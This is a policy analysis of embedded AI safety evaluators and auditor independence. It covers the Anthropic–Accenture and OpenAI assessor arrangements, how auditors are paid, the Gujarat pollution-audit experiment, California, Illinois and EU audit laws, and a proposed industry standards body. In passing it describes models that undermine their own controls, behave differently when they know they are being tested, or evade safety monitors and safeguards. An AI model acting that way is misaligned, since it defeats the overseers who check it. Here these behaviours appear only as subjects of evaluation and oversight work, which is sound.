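Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating and red-teaming models, testing safeguards, and assessing alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Of these, testing safeguards comes closest to validating a fix. An evaluator with an employee's access could have watched Anthropic build the June classifier for Fable 5, checked that the test prompts were not in its training data, and counted the false alarms.

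Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to follow its decisions about building and releasing models, speak directly to employees, verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. An outside red team can discover that a safeguard fails, but finding out whether managers knew about the failure when they released the model requires access to internal decisions.

The reporting terms were still undecided in September. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and it promised more details once the work began. Anyone relying on Faculty's findings needs to know who receives an unfavourable report, whether Anthropic can remove parts of it, and who can end the contract. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic will keep training and releasing models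 while evaluators work, which suggests that it won't delay a release until Faculty reports its findings.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Spread evenly, their combined investment is at least $400 million a year, about five times UK AISI's estimated budget and 40 times CAISI's. The money may also pay for tools and for staff who serve other clients, so it isn't the price of checking Anthropic alone. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement is non-exclusive. Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic said it would announce more evaluators "in the coming weeks".

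### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord of September, in which six companies voluntarily promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

| Assessor | What it will assess | Extent |
|---|---|---|
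| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them aligned or under control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest so far with reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
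| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Researchers placed at OpenAI, with OpenAI's own staff as their main audience |

The assessors get some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewarded models for undermining their controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo needs the checkpoints and training records to answer the first. A customer could make some progress on the second but hardly any on the others.

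OpenAI says in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. METR's actual job is limited to one training run, though it sets its own priorities within that run. METR also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and may do so again on a larger scale, once the two agree on the scope. This testing begins to fill a gap left by the Hugging Face inquiry, whose terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and fixes.

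None of this amounts to an employee's access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its access "not comparable". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees on an OpenAI-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

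An employee worried about a safeguard would therefore have to accept that the company will learn of the conversation. Few are likely to try so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over contact with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that assessors were already negotiating for small improvements in access before he left, although Altman had publicly promised them much more.

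OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The risk of leaks is a legitimate reason to limit access, but it is a weaker reason to limit conversations about safety with staff who already know what they may disclose.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that developers start with three areas: monitoring of the agents they use internally, security controls and permissions for those agents, and model alignment. It also called for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. OpenAI's first phase covers alignment and some monitoring. None of the four tasks tests agents' permissions, though agents with a route to the internet caused the July break-in. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,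 in the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### What OpenAI's assessors can publish

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. Transluce can complain to the committee directly. It will also publish a record of what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

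A second restriction, which could matter more, is that Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found a serious flaw in one, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI can ask it to cut confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, which would probably require logs from OpenAI. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also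 lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when Apollo can't establish it independently.

OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team, and may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats this control over staff and interviews as incompatible with independence. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the complaint is fair. Security screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a developer that can reject people without giving a public reason could use that power to exclude a team's most persistent investigator.

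Transluce's published terms don't specify who may end the six-week pilot early, but OpenAI hardly needs that right because it can let the agreement expire. The two sides intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while it waits for OpenAI to decide how much access to give it next. The pilot runs until about mid-January, so the full results can't appear before then.

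OpenAI also has a new legal reason to be careful about what assessors publish, because their findings could become evidence in a lawsuit. ITPro reports that California sued the company the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### The objection to Accenture

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on their findings.

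Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership in which Accenture's teams help companies adopt Claude, starting with a joint product that puts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the centre of software development. Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants for this work, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, so it would have much the same conflict there.

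If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards were weak, the finding would damage a product that thousands of Faculty's colleagues at Accenture recommend to clients. Changing who pays Faculty would not remove this conflict of interest. Even if the government paid for the evaluation, Accenture would still earn money when companies buy Claude.

The letter's rule on payment is easier to meet. A developer may pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. A fixed fee meets this rule, but the evaluator still knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract. According to Tech Policy Press, Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, also earned millions as Enron's consultant and ignored signs of fraud. Enron is a single case, but the article also cites research that finds financial auditors are systematically biased towards management when they depend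 on it.

Anthropic's announcement came out on the same day as the letter and already answered several of its points. The company considers the work too urgent to wait for a better system. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run, as it proposed in June in a policy plan called the Advanced AI Framework. Until then, it will use different funding arrangements for different evaluators. Anthropic also presents Accenture's business experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice.

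These replies justify starting with an imperfect evaluator, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Accenture's knowledge of how companies use Claude comes partly from the same business that creates the conflict. An arrangement with five years of planned investment could easily outlast the emergency that excused it. Accenture's plan to evaluate several developers would reduce its dependence on any one of them, but not on developers as a group.

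The most promising reply is that Anthropic is discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money and give readers something to compare with Faculty's work. METR has already reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the review examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and that METR expressly left the model's alignment out of the summary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text, so a developer can influence an evaluator's wording without paying it. Critics have also questioned METR's independence. David Sacks, for example, has pointed to its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff.

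### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to have yearly audits by private firms. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

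Researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors in the treatment group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

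Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in emissions between factories. This average cut was modest, but the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

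For factories in the treatment group, the experiment changed at once who chose the auditor, who paid, how much an honest auditor earned and whether anyone checked the readings, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. A fund that paid evaluators centrally but let developers keep choosing them might achieve much less.

### What carries over to AI

Factories in Gujarat could put pressure on auditors without bribing them, because they could hire a more agreeable firm the following year. Anthropic has the same power over Faculty, and OpenAI has it over all four assessors, even if it pays them nothing, because it decides whom to invite back.

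Checking the readings is much harder in AI. An engineer can return to a chimney, use an accepted method and compare the result with a legal limit. No comparable instrument exists for Apollo's question of whether training rewarded a model for undermining its controls. Two competent teams could read the same records and disagree. The developer may also have changed the model before a second team arrives, or restricted access to it, as OpenAI did with its internal model after the July attack. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, which makes a second measurement harder to compare with the first.

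A second team can repeat some parts of an evaluation. If the developer keeps a frozen copy of each model and its safeguards, the team can rerun a random sample of the prompts and reread a random sample of the transcripts. If an evaluator misreports 10 of 100 results and the second team repeats 20 chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one false result. But a model's answers vary, so the second team would have to run each prompt many times and compare success rates.

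Repeat checks of this kind would catch invented numbers, but an AI evaluator is more likely to compromise in other ways, such as choosing an easier question, stopping the search early or describing a bad result mildly. Even the unpaid METR and Redwood team made some judgement calls with future invitations in mind. A second team would need to review the choice of tests and the wording of the conclusions as well as the measurements.

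The fall in pollution also depended on conditions that are mostly missing in AI. Gujarat's factories had legal limits to meet and a regulator that could punish them if an accurate report showed they had exceeded those limits. A developer that receives an accurate but unfavourable report from an embedded evaluator may only face embarrassment. The law also required factories to admit an auditor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited theirs. Changing how evaluators are paid could therefore make reports more accurate without making the models safer.

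### Matching the conclusion to the access

Readers of a report also need to know how strong a conclusion the evaluator's access can support. Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to take much of the company's information on trust. Higher levels require more time and deeper access, so auditors can check more for themselves. At the highest level, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

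Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them, with the higher levels as future aims. This order is sensible because nobody has yet shown how to rule out deception by a company that controls the computers and the records.

When a developer reports that it has fixed a jailbreak, an evaluator who has spent a week testing the public version can conclude that specific attacks no longer work on it. If she also sees the classifier's training data and internal test results, she can judge whether the developer trained on the test or left out unfavourable runs. To conclude that the developer isn't hiding a failed version of the fix, she needs a way to find records it did not choose to show her, such as the METR and Redwood team's tracing of random messages.

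Transluce's pilot would probably belong near the bottom of the scale, because it is short and OpenAI selects the models and tests Transluce may see. The findings may still have value, but OpenAI could not fairly cite them as proof that its alignment tests are sound in general. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also Transluce's head of governance, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so evaluators are writing their own disclosure rules for now.

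Deep access doesn't make an evaluator independent. Anthropic has promised Faculty more access than OpenAI gives Transluce, but Faculty's parent company has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic than Transluce has to OpenAI. Evaluators should therefore disclose in their reports who paid for the work and any other business ties to the developer, alongside the assurance level. Access also doesn't remove the scientific limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test.

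### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Main advantage | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under assessment | Money is available quickly and in large amounts | The developer can hire someone else next time |
| A pool that all developers pay into | No single developer can punish an evaluator by withholding its fee | Developers share an interest in mild findings |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator needs no developer's money | A few donors matter a great deal, and may have ties to a developer |
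| The state | Evaluators may get legal powers and secret information | Ministers can cut the budget or influence what evaluators publish |

Developers can fund evaluation on a larger scale. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest several times as much each year as METR recently raised in commitments. A consortium that must check fixes within days is constrained by its budget for staff and computing. Developers could still provide that money without choosing who receives it.

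A pooled levy would separate those two decisions. Each developer would pay a compulsory share, perhaps based on how much computing it uses, and a body outside the developers' control would appoint the evaluators. Tech Policy Press describes an encouraging precedent, the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. The association also insured the boilers, so it could lose money if its inspections were lenient. An AI pool would lack this incentive unless its contributors also shared the cost of the harm their models cause.

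Random assignment from such a pool would work less well than it did in Gujarat, because only a handful of organisations can do the job and some of them already do business with a developer. If developers could also reject individual staff, as OpenAI can, they could undo much of the benefit. The pool's rules could limit objections to published grounds, such as a failed security check, and have someone other than the developer rule on them.

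Philanthropic funding suits work that developers and governments would rather not pay for, such as investigating an embarrassing incident. But the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to enter, and a donor who owns shares in one AI company has an interest in how evaluators judge that company's rivals. State funding can come with a legal right of entry, which none of the private arrangements provides, but the department in charge may have its own interest in the findings, as in the Fable 5 dispute.

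A consortium could combine these sources, using a levy for routine tests of fixes, public money for work that needs classified knowledge, and donations for inquiries that no developer has requested. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. Several sources of money would help avoid that only if they paid for separate teams. If all the money went to the same few specialists, a developer would still need to persuade only a few people.

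## Laws that license or require private auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and will decide whether to invite them back. Two American states passed laws in 2026 that limit this freedom. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but it doesn't license the auditors. California will register and license auditors, though hiring one will be voluntary. The European Union has the strongest formal power, because its AI Act lets the European Commission examine a model without the developer's consent.

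### Registered auditors in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Both laws deal with the "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For leading developers, the most relevant state law is SB 53 of 2025, which requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. A covered audit of one of these developers would therefore largely compare its conduct with its own framework.

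From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that names the standards it applies. The law does not require an exam or a minimum record of past work. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

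The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it materially helped to design.
- Nobody on the audit team may look for a job at the audited company during the audit.
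- Nobody may join the team who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with a material role in the matter under audit.

The second rule would bar red-teamers who had done much of the design work on a classifier from later conducting a covered audit of it. The first would probably keep Accenture from conducting a covered audit of Anthropic, because Accenture's consultants help other businesses adopt Claude. It is less clear whether the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, counts as a covered audit. Part of it may, because Anthropic wants its embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and SB 53 requires it to keep some of them.

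An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars job talks only during the audit, so an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of a job later. Licensed accountants and their firms can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. Accounting firms know how to test a company's internal controls, but few will be able to break a classifier.

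Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, and the law forbids auditors to punish employees who do so. If the auditor is not a licensed accountant, the agency may investigate, refer the case to the state's attorney general and remove the auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. This work requires staff, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier draft of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure is as much as CAISI spends in total, according to AP.

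### Licensed verifiers in California

SB 813 adds a higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which is an auditor that the agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a person, partnership, academic institution, non-profit or corporation act as an auditor, so a consortium formed as a legal entity could apply. It would have to show that it is competent and name the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.

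The agency still has to write the criteria, and must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept the market rate from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in the IVO's own cybersecurity. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency on these rules. Developers will therefore help decide who is qualified to assess them, though no single developer could dictate the criteria.

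Neither law gives auditors a right of access. AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, much as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI. But the auditor delivers the report to the audited company, which the law doesn't require to publish it. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but not on what they found in any particular model.

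On 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and for the registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still takes effect in 2029, so auditors won't have to join the registry for about its first year.

The order also told the agency to advise by 16 November on changes to the state's AI safety laws. One option would require large developers to host IVOs on site for periodic audits. Another would have IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. A third would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with ongoing checks by an IVO that it works. This third option comes closest to validating a fix, because an outsider would keep testing a specific safeguard.

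### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois acted first, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York had a comparable audit requirement. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with affiliated companies, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among these developers.

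From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first meeting the definition if that is later, each of these companies must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and to make no materially misleading statements about these risks.

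The act requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer uses third parties to assess dangers and safeguards, but it doesn't set a minimum for those assessments. If a framework promises two weeks of outside red-teaming before each release and the developer stops after three days, the auditor should report a deviation. If the framework had promised only three days, the developer would pass, even if three days was far too short to find the flaws.

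The auditor gets much better access than in California. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they could make it hard for the auditor to search thousands of logs or have a colleague check a calculation.

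Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report states whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the internal controls. It also names the people who took part in the audit and describes their conflicts of interest, methods and evidence. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and why.

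The developer chooses the auditor, and no state office has to approve the choice. The act requires the auditor to be competent, which includes having experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. It also rules out an auditor if either side has a "financial interest" in the other, but doesn't define the term. Owning shares would presumably count, but a partnership to sell the developer's products to businesses might not. California's wording is safer because it explicitly covers business relationships.

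The act forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't protect staff who report to the auditor. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders, employees may want that protection before they answer an auditor's questions freely.

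A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine, which makes the rules on redaction important.

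Under the act, a danger isn't catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A developer therefore couldn't dismiss dangerous information by showing that its competitors' chatbots provide it too. A consortium could adopt the same rule when it rates the severity of a flaw that several developers share.

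Outside audits are a voluntary commitment under the White House accord of 29 September but a legal requirement for developers in Illinois. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal scheme in place of its own rules only if that scheme requires audits at least as strict, so a voluntary commitment would not replace the Illinois audit.

### The European Commission's own power

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than relying only on auditors the developer chooses. It can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from its scientific advisory panel. The Commission can demand access to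 the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn from the market. A neutral consortium has much to gain from this arrangement because experts appointed by the Commission would work under its legal right of access, while METR and UK AISI depend on developers' goodwill. However, the Commission would decide what the experts examine, and it has an interest in how well Europe's AI rules appear to work.

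The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers routine outside testing. Besides testing their models themselves, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the most capable ones for systemic risks. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and adequate information security. The code exempts a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It also exempts a developer that searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. Because so few organisations are qualified, developers may be able to use the second exemption honestly.

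Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, which evaluators need to rate severity. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

| Law | Compliance with the company's own plan | Danger of a model | Success of a particular fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (California) | Yes, where state law requires the plan | Only as far as the audited controls concern it | The auditor may suggest remedies but need not test them |
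| SB 813 (California) | Possible | Yes, if a developer hires an IVO to assess it | Possible, if the developer asks for it |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year | Only whether the developer made the assessments it promised | Only whether the developer tested the fix as it promised |
| AI Act (EU) | The standard is the Act, not the plan | Yes, for systemic risks | The Commission could evaluate the model again after ordering a repair |

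None of these laws would have guaranteed an assessment of Fable 5's new classifier while the model was offline in June 2026. An Illinois audit could have come almost a year later, and it would have checked whether Anthropic followed its framework, not how often the classifier failed. The Commission could have tested the classifier itself, but it has to consult a board of member states first. The California scheme would have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department a list of designated verifiers, which would have saved some time if they could agree on one.

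### What Europe's device certifiers missed

Europe has relied on licensed private certifiers for decades. A manufacturer of riskier medical devices needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national authority has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, which comes from the German tradition of steam boiler inspection associations.

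For years, the breast implant maker PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. Surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world by the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP's private auditor, TÜV Rheinland, had visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but had not examined its business records or had the implants tested.

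The rules at the time required TÜV Rheinland to assess PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design documents, and visit regularly to check that PIP was still applying the system. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left national law to determine the certifier's liability to patients.

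The German federal court then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts disagreed with each other for years about the same certifier and implants, until the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A clearer statement of the certifier's duties would have helped both the patients and TÜV Rheinland.

The EU later imposed the duties that the court had found missing. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product or of the production process. It also tightened the rules for designating these bodies, and experts from the Commission and other countries now help assess them. Fewer bodies qualified at first, and they couldn't process all the certificates in time. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for older devices, in some cases to the end of 2028. Stricter licensing can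 therefore cause a shortage of qualified auditors, which already limits AI evaluation.

The yearly audit in Illinois checks whether the developer follows its own system. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model, just as TÜV Rheinland didn't have to cut open an implant under the old device rules. Illinois lets the auditor demand whatever records are reasonably necessary, and an auditor who knows the PIP case would use that right. The auditor could trace random log entries back to their source, as the METR and Redwood team did at OpenAI, and compare the classifier on sale with the one in the test report. A better law would require such checks. Surprise checks are easier for AI than for implants, because an auditor can buy an ordinary customer account and test the product without telling anyone.

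### Competition among verifiers

Supporters of licensed verifiers expect them to be faster and more expert than a government office. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the general case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw a licence. Clark's company would be among those regulated, so he has a stake in the proposal.

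California licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) but doesn't require anyone to buy their services or set the outcomes they must verify. For example, the state has set no limit on a model's failure rate, so an IVO needn't show that a model meets one. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) attributes the idea for the bill to Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both SB 813 and AB 1405, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry shouldn't "grade its own homework".

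Competition can improve tests if customers want accurate verdicts. But a developer may prefer a favourable verdict, and under SB 813 each organisation applying to be an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Suppose one IVO tests classifiers with fixed prompts and another lets skilled attackers adapt for a month. Both could meet the state's criteria and report their results truthfully. A developer that wants a clean report would hire the first, so the IVO with the harder test would lose business even without bribes or threats.

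In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with the same faults as one already withdrawn from sale, and found notified bodies, the organizations that certify medical devices in the EU, ready to approve it. A manufacturer needed only one certificate to sell throughout the EU, so the most lenient certifier could set the standard for everyone. California and Illinois run a similar risk because both let the company choose its auditor, as Gujarat did before the experiment with pollution auditors.

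The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection at a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, said that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality (testimony reported by Citizen Portal). The final law calls for auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a qualification that partly supports her point. The registry was still worth starting because it will create a record of complaints and missing access. But the agency could make it much harder for developers to shop for a lenient verifier by setting a few tests that every IVO has to run, and by requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached, including those they dropped.

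### What a certificate is worth in court

Critics also fear that developers will buy audits mainly for protection against lawsuits. The first version of SB 813 justified that fear. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that a developer whose model had a certificate from a designated private body would have been immune from civil claims for harm the model caused. A developer with a lenient certifier could have saved large sums, and injured people would have lost their claims.

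The final law contains no such immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises companies that an audit can help reduce their liability. A developer could cite the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the injured person could reply that the audit covered only the company's paperwork, or that the developer did nothing about the flaw the auditor had found.

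The protection a certificate gives will depend on whether judges check that the audit covered the safeguard that failed. AB 1405 helps judges check this by requiring the report to state its scope and limitations and the auditor to keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

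## The standards body proposed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the laws in California and Illinois, each developer picks its own auditor. A single industry-wide standards body could limit that choice, and in 2026 the largest developers began to plan one. In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that the industry would fund and the US government would supervise. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a version without government supervision, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Both plans borrow from self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members. American stockbrokers and nuclear power stations have had such bodies for decades, but a federal agency also regulates each industry.

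### What Hassabis proposed

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. The essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, describes a board with an independent majority, alongside people from industry and government. If the independent members were a minority, developers could outvote them.

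The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model above certain scores as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open. Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

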